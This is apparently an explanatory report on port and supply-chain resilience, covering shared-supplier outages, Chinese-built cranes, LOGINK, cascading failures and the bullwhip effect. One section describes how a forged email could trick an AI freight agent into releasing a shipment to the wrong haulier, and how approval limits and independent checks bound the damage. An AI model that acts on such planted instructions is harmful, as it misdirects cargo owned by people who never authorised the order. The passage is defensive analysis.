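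A ransomware attack detected on 19 September 2025 targeted Collins Aerospace's Muse system, which lets airlines share check-in desks and baggage equipment. Computer Weekly reported disruption at airports including Heathrow, Berlin, Brussels and Dublin, where staff switched to manual procedures. DW reported that Brussels cancelled half its flights that Sunday, and Verdict reported another 60 cancellations there on the Monday.

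RTX, Collins' parent company, said the attack affected only passenger check-in and baggage drop (quoted in BeyondMachines, *Major cyberattack on Collins Aerospace disrupts European airport operations*, 2025). Some freight was probably still late, because passenger aircraft carry cargo in their holds, and cargo booked on a cancelled flight has to wait for another.

### Many small outages or a few large ones

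Suppliers can reasonably argue that a small terminal with two IT staff will probably have more outages than a large supplier and take longer to fix them. AWS engineers found the source of their fault in 50 minutes, in the middle of the night. The Santos port authority still lacked some systems a month after the attack there, although recovering erased data is harder than correcting a faulty record.

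Amar More, whose company Kale Logistics Solutions sells shared port platforms, told The Loadstar that these platforms can improve security. Small freight firms with weak defences already connect to ports and customs, he argued, and a shared platform can block infected files from all of them. If the platform fails, he said, a synchronised copy in another location can take over in 30 to 35 minutes. Recovery that fast would make most outages trivial for cargo, but the figure comes from a vendor, and a synchronised copy may also receive corrupted records from the original.

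Sharing a system therefore replaces frequent small outages with rare large ones. In the earlier example of two ports with separate systems, each port is down on 1% of days and both are down on 0.11%. If they moved to one shared system that was down on 0.3% of days, each port would lose 70% fewer days, but an importer who needs only one port to be open would find both closed almost three times as often. To leave the importer no worse off, the shared system could be down on no more than 0.11% of days, about a ninth of the downtime of each separate system.

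The ports choose the system, but their customers bear much of the cost when the ports all stop at once, and the supplier may pay little of it. Coyer and Alafriz report in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (2025) that contracts and insurance give companies little relief in a widespread outage.

The length of outages matters as well as their number, because a closure twice as long causes about four times as much waiting. A supplier that fails half as often but takes twice as long to recover causes about twice as much waiting, even though its total downtime is the same.

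Settling the question for a particular pair of sites would take four figures:

- how often each system fails, and for how long, including short outages
- how many of those outages also stop the site that is supposed to take over
- how much cargo each site can still move without the system
- how much spare capacity the other site has.

Operators are least likely to have the second figure. They could start by listing everything the two sites share, including security software, cloud regions and any AI models.

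Public records cover only part of the first figure. AWS publishes a summary of every outage with broad and significant effects, but ports rarely report failures in their own server rooms, which makes the large supplier look worse. GeekWire lists major outages from the Virginia region in 2017, 2021 and 2023, so the 2025 outage was the fourth in nine years. If each had lasted 15 hours, the region would have been disrupted for about 0.08% of the time, less than the 0.11% in the example. But if the ports' own systems failed on only 0.5% of days, both would be down on about 0.05% of days, and keeping them separate would be better for the importer.

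A large supplier is probably the right choice for a haulier or a small terminal, whose own servers would be likely to fail more often. Sharing a supplier is much riskier for two sites that are supposed to back each other up, and they should at least keep their backups with different suppliers.

### How Tuas is trying to foresee outages

PSA is working with the network equipment maker Cisco on a tool to find such dependencies at Tuas. *Cisco and PSA advance smart port resilience* (Strong, 2026) describes a trial that will bring live performance data from the port's applications, computers and networks into one view. AI will map which services depend on which equipment, help engineers trace the cause of a fault, and recommend a repair. The eventual aim is to predict outages. The first trials will be in a test area at the port's second phase.

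The map may prove more useful than the predictions. A failing disk or a slowly filling queue gives some warning, so a program that monitors thousands of them could well detect a problem before a person does. CrowdStrike's update gave no warning inside the ports it stopped, because the fault came from outside and crashed computers at once. But a map showing that the main system and its backup ran the same security program would have given engineers a reason to update them on different days.

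## Single points of control: who can direct or switch off the machines

A single point of control is a component or party that can direct or halt the whole system. Unlike a single point of failure, it can do harm while everything works. Someone with the power to stop a port can do so even when nothing in it is faulty. An outsider who can give orders to the terminal operating system could release the container of kettles to the wrong truck, or copy the list of what every container holds, and the screens would look normal.

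A fleet management program can be both a single point of failure and a single point of control. A standby copy protects the terminal against a crash, but not against an intruder with a valid login, because the copy accepts commands from the same accounts.

Some single points of control, such as a button that halts every driverless vehicle in the yard, exist for a good reason. Nobody should have to repair a vehicle there without that button.

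### Ability, intention and evidence

People arguing about foreign equipment in ports often confuse three claims: that a supplier could halt the machines, that it wants to, and that it has. An engineer can check the first by inspecting the equipment. The second is a judgement about a company and its government, and their intentions can change within a crane's working life. Proving the third requires records from the machines.

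Remote shutdowns have happened in other industries. CNN reported in 2022 that Russian troops had taken harvesters from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, but could not start them because of a remote lock. In 2023 security researchers in Poland said that trains built by Newag contained code that stopped them from running after a stay in a rival's workshop. Newag denied putting it there.

### Chinese-built cranes in American ports

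Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries (ZPMC), a Chinese state-owned company, makes most of the world's quay cranes. Van der Poel's *STS 2025 order book & trends* (2026) covers 197 cranes delivered in 2025, of which almost 70% came from ZPMC and more than 80% from Chinese makers. ZPMC built about 80% of the quay cranes in use in the United States, according to US Coast Guard Cyber Command's *2025CTIME Chinese Cranes Special Edition*. The US Maritime Administration estimated in its *Study of Cybersecurity and National Security Threats* (2024) that 209 ZPMC cranes of all types were working in at least 23 American ports.

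In March 2024 a congressional investigation reported that some of these cranes carried cellular modems, which connect a machine to the mobile phone network. The modems were not in the purchase contracts, and port officials could not explain them. Coast Guard Cyber Command describes a modem on a spreader, the frame that grips the container. The modem was missing from the electrical drawings, and it bypassed the port's network security to connect to a computer with full control of the spreader. Someone with access to the modem could have stopped the spreader, probably even against the driver's commands. The cranes did not use the modems in normal work and no longer have them.

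Other modems, in the cranes' lifts, had the obvious purpose of letting a trapped worker call for help. They did not appear to be connected to the cranes' internal systems.

The spreader modem is good evidence that someone could control part of one crane, but halting a terminal would require similar access to most of its cranes. The Coast Guard is also concerned about ordinary maintenance features. In its notice, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it says the cranes may, by design, be "controlled, serviced and programmed from remote locations".

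The case for intent rests mostly on Chinese law. Coast Guard Cyber Command says Chinese law requires ZPMC to let the country's authorities review its source code and inspect its systems. Sadler (2026) told a congressional committee that a Chinese law in force since 2017 treats transport infrastructure as a national asset. These laws would make it hard for ZPMC to refuse a request from its government, but they are not evidence that the government has made one.

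There is no public evidence that anyone has misused foreign-made cranes in US ports. Coast Guard teams had examined more than 92 of them by the time of the US Maritime Administration (MARAD) study. They found poor passwords and outdated software, as they did in other port equipment, but no weaknesses unique to foreign cranes. MARAD repeatedly asked officials whether they knew of any such crane being exploited, and they always said no.

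Coast Guard Cyber Command says most of its crane missions looked for weaknesses rather than intruders, so they may have missed one. It also expects an intruder to use the crane's own functions, which would be hard to tell from normal work unless the port kept good records.

ZPMC and Chinese officials have called concerns about Chinese-built port cranes "paranoid", according to WorkBoat's *Maritime vulnerabilities coast guard focusing on cybersecurity threats*. The American port industry responded by citing testimony from Rear Admiral John Vann, then head of Coast Guard Cyber Command, that his teams had found no malware (*Ports Provide Context Refuting Overblown Reports of “Chinese Spy Cranes”*, reposted by plawiuk, 2024). Defense Daily's *Coast Guard Sees Cyber Vulnerabilities In Chinese-Built Port Cranes* reported that Vann also said the weaknesses came from connections meant for monitoring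 and maintenance.

The spreader modem could plausibly have been for maintenance too. A manufacturer might fit one to track wear on its spreaders, though it would normally tell the customer and include the modem in the drawings. On the public evidence, remote control of some cranes was possible and hostile intent is a reasonable worry, but sabotage is unproven.

A port could also spend so much on securing its cranes that it neglects easier ways for attackers to get in. Murray (2026) writes in *High-tech boardings and old-school threats* that Coast Guard teams found the biggest threats to American ports were often as basic as a phishing email.

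### Secret rules and a suspended tariff

The U.S. Coast Guard has issued two sets of security requirements for owners and operators of Chinese-made quay cranes. It announced the first in *Issuance of Maritime Security (MARSEC) Directive 105-4* (February 2024) and the second, which adds to the first, in *Issuance of Maritime Security (MARSEC) Directive 105-5* (November 2024). The text of 105-5 is not public because it contains sensitive security information, so outsiders cannot judge whether it closes the security gaps.

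The US government also tried to make Chinese cranes more expensive. In October 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative announced an extra duty of 100% on them (USTR, 2025). It was to start on 9 November, with exemptions for some cranes under older contracts (MLex, *USTR sets crane, cargo tariffs for Nov. 9*, 2025). Washington suspended the duty from 10 November under a trade deal with China, so it applied for a day at most. The suspension now runs until 9 January 2027 (Schuler, *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension*, 2026), and the duty could return the next day.

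Even a permanent tariff would work slowly, because it would not remove the cranes already in use. Van der Poel puts a quay crane's life at 15–20 years. If American ports replaced 5% of their cranes each year and never bought another from ZPMC, ZPMC's share would still be about 40% after ten years. The ports would also be competing for a small supply, since makers outside China delivered fewer than 40 of the 197 cranes in van der Poel's count.

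### LOGINK and the power to watch

LOGINK, China's state-backed logistics platform, carries information about cargo rather than commands to machines. It began in 2007 as a project to cut freight costs in Zhejiang province, according to *LOGINK* (2022), a staff report from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It joined a network with Japanese and South Korean ports in 2010 and expanded worldwide after 2014. Zhejiang's transport department runs it with subsidies from China's transport ministry. The platform is free, but users must adopt its data standards.

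Firms use the LOGINK platform to track ships and cargo, exchange documents, compare prices and file customs paperwork. Its operators claim it also provides the satellite positions of more than five million trucks. LOGINK had agreements with at least 24 ports worldwide, according to MARAD's *2025-006-Worldwide-Foreign Adversarial Technological, Physical, and Cyber Influence* (2025). An agreement might cover anything from ship arrival times to full cargo records, so the number of ports is a poor measure of the data China receives.

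The commission's staff warned that the Chinese government could use the data to find weak points in American supply chains and to track US military cargo on commercial ships. The Baker Institute's *China’s LOGINK Logistics Platform and Its Strategic Potential* adds that Chinese logistics firms with privileged access could underbid rivals, win more business and so bring more data onto the platform.

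LOGINK says that users share only the data they choose, but the commission's staff considered its security unclear. The assurance also does little for the importer of the kettles, who may never have joined LOGINK, because a port or shipping line could still share the container's record.

*US alarm about LOGINK shows China's transformational edge*, published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, calls the American warnings "paranoid and biased" and argues that companies from many countries take part in port operations. They do, and any shared port platform collects sensitive data. LOGINK differs because a government runs it and could combine records from many countries.

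MARAD thinks LOGINK very likely gives China access to sensitive logistics data, but this doesn't show that China has misused it. Misuse would be hard to detect, because copying a cargo record doesn't delay the cargo. The lack of a well-known case is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour for LOGINK than for cranes, where a shutdown would leave a ship waiting.

LOGINK could gain some power to halt cargo if a port came to depend on it for customs messages. A port that only sends LOGINK copies of its records could disconnect and keep operating.

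### Owners, software suppliers and maintenance firms

Terminal ownership is much less concentrated than crane manufacturing. The consultancy Drewry found that 19 global operators handled 49.9% of the world's container throughput in 2025, up from 48.8% in 2024 (PortNews, *19 global terminal operators lift market share to 49.9% in 2025*, 2026). The largest, PSA, handled 69.9 million of 994 million TEU, or about 7%, which is roughly a tenth of ZPMC's share of new quay cranes.

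Drewry's figures measure ownership, which is not quite the same as control. They divide each terminal's cargo among its owners in proportion to their stakes. A company with 51% of a terminal that handles 10 million TEU gets credit for 5.1 million, although it may be able to direct all 10 million. Concentration within a country can also be higher than the world average. When Transnet took Navis offline in December 2026, one owner's decision stopped five South African terminals.

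An owner exercises control openly, by giving orders to managers and staff, and governments can intervene before a sale. For example, regulatory barriers have delayed a bid by the investment company BlackRock and the terminal operator TiL for Hutchison Ports' international terminals.

A software supplier may serve several competing terminals without owning any of them. It can change how they all work by issuing a new version of its program. If the program needs a current licence to run, the supplier can also halt it by refusing to renew the licence.

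Remote maintenance can give an outside technician direct access to a running machine. Ports allow it because the central computers of a quay crane sit about as high as the top of a 20-storey building, and the lift is small and slow. Coast Guard Cyber Command found that crane technicians, who often have no training in computer security, ask vendors for remote help or install their own remote connections to avoid the climb.

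These routes can belong to companies in different countries. One terminal could have a Singaporean owner, American planning software and Chinese cranes. Chinese-made ZPMC cranes that read container numbers automatically commonly send their camera images over the internet to ABB, a Swiss company, for processing. Banning Chinese suppliers would not by itself close that connection.

A trustworthy supplier can also lose control of its product. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence agency tampered with software from SolarWinds, an American company, and nearly 18,000 customers received the altered version. The agency then spied on a small number of them. A port therefore has to consider both who owns a supplier and who could take over the supplier's access.

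Coast Guard Cyber Command found the best crane security at ports that had challenged vendors' access terms while negotiating contracts. CSIS's *Maritime Port Digitization and Systemic Cyber Risk* recommends that the US government require enforceable access rules in contracts with critical vendors. Access terms are easier to negotiate or impose before the port has paid for the crane.

### What a fleet manager or AI agent is allowed to do

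Coordinating machines through one system concentrates control inside a terminal. The control system at Yangshan Phase IV could halt every driverless vehicle there by no longer sending them jobs. A vehicle's sensors may prevent a collision, but they cannot detect that the vehicle is carrying the wrong container.

A program's power depends on its permissions, the list of actions that other systems will accept from its account. A program that can dispatch vehicles can idle the yard or fill it with badly placed containers. One that can release cargo can release it to someone with no right to it, without stopping any machines. One that can place orders can spend the owner's money on goods nobody needs and fill a warehouse with them.

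Criminals have already exploited control over the release of cargo. Between 2011 and 2013, drug traffickers used hackers to find containers at the port of Antwerp and collect them before their owners arrived. The port kept working during this time, which the traffickers needed in order to collect the containers.

AI agents are vulnerable to the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy described it in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. The compiler was allowed to write to a protected folder that also held billing records. A user without that permission told it to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records because the computer had checked the compiler's permissions rather than the user's.

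An AI agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because it takes instructions in ordinary language and may read emails and documents from strangers. If a forged email tricks an agent into releasing a shipment of kettles to a different haulier, the agent sends the order from its own account, so the terminal operating system accepts it as if the agent's owner had approved it. The system would also accept a mistaken order from an agent that had misread a genuine email.

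AI tools for managing freight are already on sale. The website that carries Freight Right's *Proposed Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs*, for example, advertises a way to "Book, Quote and Manage Freight with Ai". Companies seem to limit permissions where money is at stake, according to the MIT and Mecalux survey of warehouses.

The damage from a bad instruction depends on how fast the agent acts and how long it takes someone to notice. An agent that releases 60 containers an hour could wrongly release 240 if a supervisor checks its work every four hours. If it needed approval to release more than ten an hour, it could wrongly release at most 40 without approval in that time.

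A check by another system can offer more protection than a speed limit. Ferrovalle's customs rule, for example, stops a bad plan from putting an uncleared container on a train. The rule works whether the program that made the plan was deceived or mistaken, provided that program cannot also edit the customs record. The check is useful however well the program decides, because even a very good one can receive false information.

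### Two ports with the same software

Suppose two ports run identical terminal operating systems from the same supplier. At Port A, the supplier can change the software whenever it likes, as it can at 20 other terminals. Port B's staff test all changes and install only those they approve.

A flaw already in the software could cause a common-cause failure at both ports, but of the two, the supplier directly controls only Port A. The supplier, or an intruder in its systems, could immediately halt Port A and the 20 other terminals. To halt Port B, they would have to get its staff to install a harmful change, and the staff might learn of problems elsewhere before installing it.

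Port B has this protection only if its approval covers every route into the system. It would lose much of the benefit if the supplier kept a permanent maintenance login or could switch off the licence remotely.

Testing updates before installing them delays security fixes. Suppose the supplier issues one security fix a month, which Port A installs at once and Port B tests for 14 days first. Port B then spends 168 days a year with a flaw that the supplier has already fixed. If attackers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting it each day, the delay adds about 1.7 percentage points to Port B's yearly risk of a break-in.

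If a harmful update would do as much damage as a break-in, testing is worthwhile when it has more than a 1.7% chance a year of preventing such an update. But tests will miss some harmful updates, and if they catch only one in four, the chance of receiving one must be above 6.7% a year to justify testing. Cutting the delay to two days would lower that threshold to about 1%, provided the shorter tests caught the same share.

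These probabilities are invented, but they show that Port B should try to approve fixes faster before it gives up approval. The calculation slightly overstates the case for Port A because it counts only the damage at one port. A harmful change sent to 21 terminals at once could leave ships with nowhere to go.

MARAD's 2025 advisory contains the same conflict. It told ports to install security fixes as soon as possible, but also to have vendors make updates in person whenever they could and to discourage remote updates. Five teams, each updating one ZPMC crane per working day, would need more than eight weeks to reach all 209 in MARAD's estimate. MARAD has since replaced that advisory, and *2026-007-Worldwide-Worldwide-Foreign Adversarial Technological, Physical, and Cyber Influence* (2026) is a newer version.

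A supervised connection is a reasonable compromise for urgent fixes. For cranes that are normally cut off from other networks, Coast Guard Cyber Command recommends choosing one cable for outside access, telling security staff when someone connects it, and disconnecting it when the work is done. Port B could let a supplier install an approved fix this way within hours if it had a technician on shift to connect and disconnect the cable.

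## How a stoppage spreads through supply chains

A stopped port can halt a factory whose computers have no connection to it, because the factory runs out of parts. This is a cascading failure, in which one unit's failure causes the units that depend on it to fail in turn, often days apart. It differs from a common-cause failure such as CrowdStrike's faulty update, which stopped terminals in Felixstowe and Rotterdam on the same morning without either stoppage causing the other.

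The delay before a shortage spreads gives people time to intervene. A stock of parts can end a cascade by keeping a factory running until the port reopens, but it cannot keep a computer from crashing. Some disruptions involve both simultaneous failures and a cascade. For example, an attack might stop five terminals at once, and their customers might then run out of goods one after another.

### Parts, diverted ships and power

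Missing inputs are the simplest way for a stoppage to spread. A factory that makes kettles from imported heating elements stops when it runs out of them, and its customers then run out of kettles. Losses can also spread upstream to suppliers, because a stopped factory no longer orders steel or cardboard boxes.

Diverted cargo can clog ports that are working normally. Suppose a port that handles 80 containers an hour closes for seven days, and its ships split equally between two neighbours. Each neighbour also normally handles 80 an hour and could handle 100, but it now receives 120. Its queue grows by 20 an hour and reaches 3,360 containers by the end of the week. Clearing the queue takes another week, so the neighbouring ports' customers face two weeks of delays. If four such neighbours shared the cargo, each would receive exactly 100 an hour and no queue would form. Shipping lines seldom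 switch ports for a short closure, so this matters mainly in long ones.

Failures can also pass back and forth between networks that depend on each other. Phone masts and data centres run on electricity, while grid operators need communications to control power stations. A power failure can therefore cut communications, which makes the power failure worse.

### How stock slows a cascade

Suppose a port stops for seven days. An importer of heating elements has two days of stock, the kettle factory it supplies has three, and the shop that sells the kettles has five. The importer can keep supplying the factory for two days and then loses five. The factory covers three of those five days from its own stock and loses two. The shop covers both of those and loses none. Halving everyone's stock changes the result a great deal:

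| Firm | Days of stock | Days lost | Days of stock, halved | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Kettle factory | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Shop | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |

Each firm loses as many days as the stoppage lasts, minus the days of supply held in stock between it and the port, including its own stock. The three firms lose a total of 7 days if their stocks are full and 12.5 days if their stocks are half full.

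Stock used during one stoppage can't protect the chain during the next unless someone replaces it first. After the first stoppage, the importer and the factory have no stock left, and the shop has enough for three days. If a second seven-day stoppage began before they restocked, the importer and the factory would each lose seven days and the shop would lose four.

The example assumes that no firm can find another supplier or catch up by working overtime. It also assumes that normal deliveries resume as soon as the port reopens, although a port usually needs much longer to clear its backlog.

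### A model of sudden collapse

The best-known model of networks that need each other leaves out stock altogether. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, described two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. The journal Nature published the work in 2010. Every power station depends on one computer, and that computer depends on the same station for electricity. A cascade then runs as follows:

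1. Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them fail too.
2. The losses break each network into pieces. The model treats only the largest piece as working, so everything cut off from it also fails.
3. Each new failure takes out its partner in the other network, which may cut off more stations or computers.
4. The failures continue back and forth until no more occur.

If each station or computer has an average of four links within its own network, a single network collapses only after 75% of its members have failed. With two interdependent networks, the figure is about 39%. At that point, the working part of each network drops suddenly from about 31% to almost nothing. In a single network, the working part shrinks gradually to nothing, as *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains.

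Highly connected hubs help a single network survive random failures, but they make two networks that depend on each other more fragile if the average number of links stays the same. This is because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected member of the other. A very large port, for example, might rely on one small substation.

These results depend on strong assumptions: links are random, every member depends completely on one partner, anything cut off fails at once, and nobody repairs anything. These assumptions do not fit a terminal with a diesel generator, or a port that has lost contact with most other ports but can still unload the ship at its quay.

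*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) extends the model to networks in which only some members need a partner. If few enough do, the network declines gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. Backup generators can therefore protect other sites as well as the ones that own them, because each generator removes a path along which failures can spread. The model is useful for finding dangerous dependencies, but its thresholds are not predictions for real ports.

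### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents, called a system tightly coupled if its steps cannot wait, must happen in a fixed order, and have little spare stock or equipment. Substitutes are available only if the designers planned for them. In a loosely coupled system, people have time to improvise.

Perrow's theory also requires what he called interactive complexity, meaning that failures combine in ways operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. He argued that tightly coupled systems with this second feature will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. A factory that stops for lack of parts is tightly coupled to the port, but the cause of its stoppage is clear. The theory better fits a fault inside the terminal, where planning software, vehicle controllers and safety systems may interact in unexpected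 ways.

Perrow classed most manufacturing as loosely coupled, which is hard to reconcile with a car factory that keeps only a few hours' worth of some parts. But he placed systems on his chart by judgement, and without a measure of coupling the theory is hard to test, because it is too easy to call a system tightly coupled after it has failed. Analysts can at least count days of stock and the number of alternative suppliers.

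### Losses among NotPetya's customers

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) measured how far losses from NotPetya, the malware that disabled Maersk in 2017, spread to other firms. It identified eight listed companies that the malware damaged, along with 233 of their customers and 320 of their suppliers. It compared the change in each customer's profits with the change at firms of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from any of the eight.

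Customers' operating profits fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to their assets, about a quarter of the median firm's profit rate. On a conservative estimate, the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion the eight companies reported. The researchers found no significant effect on suppliers or on the customers' own customers.

Alternative suppliers made a large difference. Customers with at least five suppliers in the same industry as the damaged company had no fall in profits. Affected customers maintained investment and employment by using up cash and drawing on bank credit. Many later found new suppliers or dropped the damaged one.

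Gofman (2020), in comments also titled *Pirates without Borders*, pointed out that a cyberattack can spread through computer systems as well as through sales and credit. If NotPetya had infected the customers directly, some of their losses would not have been caused by missing supplies. Direct infection is unlikely to be the main explanation, because having five suppliers does not protect a company from malware.

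The fourfold figure is still a poor multiplier for port closures. Maersk and FedEx accounted for only $700 million of the $1.8 billion, and the drug maker Merck for almost as much. Some of the customers' lost sales may also have gone to competitors, which would widen the measured gap between affected and unaffected firms without any loss to the economy as a whole.

### An earthquake that travelled further

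Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) found a much longer cascade after the earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in March 2011, although the four worst-affected prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output. They used records of who bought from whom for about half of all Japanese firms. They excluded firms based in those prefectures, since damaged roads or power lines could have affected them directly. They then grouped firms one to four supply-chain links from the disaster area by distance and compared them with firms at least five links away.

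In the year after the disaster, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower among direct customers of firms in the disaster area, 2.8 points lower among those customers' customers, and 2.1 points lower among firms four links downstream. Growth was also 3.1 points lower among the disaster-area firms' direct suppliers and 1.0 point lower among firms four links upstream.

Carvalho and colleagues estimated, using a model of the whole economy, that the disaster reduced Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction would have been 0.21 points. The links accounted for more than half of the reduction.

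The earthquake destroyed buildings and equipment, whereas many of NotPetya's victims were back at work within three or four weeks. A longer stoppage uses up stock at more firms, as in the kettle example, so it should spread further. Part of the difference may also come from the data. The Japanese records include small firms, while the NotPetya study covers mostly large listed ones. These larger firms may have had enough cash and suppliers that losses two links away were too small to detect.

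### Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers

When a cyberattack stopped Jaguar Land Rover's factories in September 2025, much of the harm fell on its suppliers. The carmaker halted production at its main British plants for about five weeks and built nearly 5,000 fewer vehicles each week. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack…* reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, put the cost to the country at £1.9 billion (range £1.6–2.1 billion) and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations.

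Jaguar Land Rover had almost a thousand direct suppliers and thousands of indirect ones. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the carmaker, which DW describes as more for the suppliers' benefit than the company's.

According to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, the carmaker was expected to bear over half the cost, more than all other firms combined. By contrast, customers of the firms NotPetya hit directly lost four times as much as those firms did. The methods behind these figures differ too much to establish that NotPetya's cascade was more than four times as strong. Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025) notes that the Centre's estimate covers only Britain and relies on public data rather than figures confirmed by the company. The insurance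 industry funds the Centre.

The ONS, Britain's statistics office, reported that vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP growth. Output of metals and metal products fell by 1.6%, perhaps partly because of lost orders. The ONS later revised the fall in vehicle output to 29.5% and reported growth of 9.6% in October and 25.5% in November. These changes left vehicle output in November about 3% below its August level.

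Britain's costliest known cyberattack was a disaster for some towns and suppliers, but its effect on the whole economy was too small to distinguish from other changes. Statisticians first estimated that GDP fell by 0.1% in September, then revised this to a rise of 0.1%, according to STV News' *UK economy grows by 0.3% in November in steeper jump than expected*.

### Insurers' scenarios

Insurers have imagined far larger losses. Lloyd's *Single cyber attack on Asia-Pac ports could cost $110bn* presents a 2019 scenario, written by University of Cambridge researchers, in which a computer virus infects 15 ports in Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and China. Losses range from $40.8 billion in the mildest version to $109.8 billion in the most extreme, according to the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Shen attack cyber risk scenario*.

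The scenario begins with a common-cause failure, in which one virus closes many ports, and the disruption then cascades among their customers. Its extreme version costs about 12 times the $9.1 billion that Crosignani and colleagues' figures give for NotPetya's direct victims and their customers combined. No attack is known to have closed 15 major ports at once, so the estimate can't be checked against a real event. Lloyd's is also a market for insurance against such losses. The figure can help an insurer judge whether it could pay the claims, but it doesn't measure how likely they are.

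Port operators would make half of the insured claims, companies along the supply chain 21%, and logistics and cargo-handling firms 16%, according to Insurance Journal (2019). After NotPetya, by contrast, customers bore about 80% of the measured losses. Both patterns could hold if ports are better insured than the firms that depend on them, in which case insurance claims would miss much of the loss from a cascade.

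### Why cascades end

Firms respond to disruptions in ways that simple models leave out, such as buying from other suppliers, using another port, changing the product or making up lost output later. Redekar and colleagues cite simulations by Wei, Chen and Rose in which replacing inputs and imports and moving production elsewhere reduced GDP losses from port disruptions by over 90%. This figure is an estimate of what these responses could achieve, rather than a measure of what firms have achieved in practice.

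The Japanese evidence is less encouraging. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that firms could replace one purchased input with another to some extent, but that labour and machinery were poor replacements for missing inputs. For example, extra workers cannot assemble a kettle without a heating element. Crosignani and colleagues likewise found losses concentrated among customers of suppliers whose products were hard to replace.

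Substitution also works better for one firm than for a whole industry. A supplier with 10% spare capacity can take on a few of a rival's customers but not all of them. Real cascades therefore tend to end early when the stoppage is short and the goods are ordinary. A long stoppage in the supply of a specialised part could spread much more like the cascades in the pessimistic models.

### Whether AI planning thins stocks or finds substitutes

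Cyber Readiness Institute's *The Growing Cyber Risk to Supply Chains* argues that AI-driven planning and purchasing bring great efficiency but also "systemic fragility". A standard formula for safety stock, the extra stock that covers unexpected demand, shows how this could happen:

safety stock = *z* × *σ* × √*L*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the daily forecasting error, *L* is the number of days needed to restock, and *z* depends on the risk of running out that the firm will accept. For a 95% chance of not running out, *z* is about 1.65. Suppose the shop sells 100 kettles a day, its daily forecasting error has a standard deviation of 60, and restocking takes 25 days. It needs 1.65 × 60 × 5 = 495 kettles in reserve, or about five days' sales.

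If AI halves the forecasting error, the shop needs only about 250. It will run out no more often in normal times, but the formula assumes that restocking always takes 25 days. The old stock also protected the shop against a closed port, although nobody had bought it for that purpose. If the importer and the factory make the same cut, the three firms lose 12.5 days to the seven-day stoppage instead of 7.

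AI could make up for this by finding substitutes faster. With half the stock, none of the three firms would lose more than before if replacement heating elements reached the importer within four and a half days. Software might find a supplier in minutes, but a ship from China to Europe takes weeks, and the factory may have to test an unfamiliar part before using it. Faster searching helps most when a suitable replacement is already nearby or is valuable enough to send by air.

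Thinner stocks seem the more likely result, because they save money every month, while a faster search helps only during a stoppage. A planner can prevent this by setting a minimum level of stock or including port closures in the calculation. But the firm that pays for extra stock may not receive most of the benefit. If the importer held one more day of stock after the halving, each of the three firms would lose one day less, but the importer would pay for all the extra stock.

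## When AI agents decide what to order and where to send it

A firm that orders badly can create a shortage or a glut even when every port is open. Mistaken orders travel from shops back towards factories, the opposite direction to most shortages caused by a stopped port. The swings in orders tend to grow along the way, which is called the bullwhip effect. The effect is much older than AI, but some companies now let AI agents place orders or move stock, so it matters whether agents make the swings smaller or larger.

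### How four extra cases of beer become 324

The beer game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week every player orders from the next firm up the chain. Storing unsold beer costs money, and so does failing to fill an order. Deliveries take weeks, the players are not allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what shoppers buy.

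Suppose each firm's target stock is four times its average weekly demand over the last two weeks. Each week it orders what its customers have just demanded, plus any rise in that target. Shoppers who have long bought 4 cases a week start buying 8. The retailer's average rises from 4 to 6, so its target rises from 16 to 24. It orders 8 cases to replace what it sold and 8 more to reach the new target, or 16 in all. Demand at the wholesaler therefore jumps from 4 to 16. Its average rises from 4 to 10 and its target from 16 to 40, so it orders 16 + 24 = 40 cases.

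The table continues the example up the chain. It assumes that orders reach the next firm at once and cannot fall below zero.

| Cases ordered by | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer | 4 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Distributor | 4 | 112 | 112 | 0 |
| Factory (cases started) | 4 | 328 | 328 | 0 |

In week 1 each firm triples the increase it sees, so 4 extra cases at the shop become 324 at the factory. Two weeks later the factory has nothing to do, even though every firm followed a reasonable rule given what it could see.

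The jump triples at each firm because four weeks of stock divided by two weeks of averaging, plus one, is three. If the firms averaged eight weeks of demand instead, each would multiply the jump by only 1.5, and the factory would start about 24 cases. They would also take longer to notice a lasting rise.

People also undercount goods they have already ordered. In a 1989 experiment by John Sterman, which Joo and colleagues use as a benchmark, players gave goods on order only about a third of the weight they gave stock on hand, so they kept reordering beer that was already on its way. Language models playing the game also undercount goods on order, according to *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026).

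### AI agents against student teams

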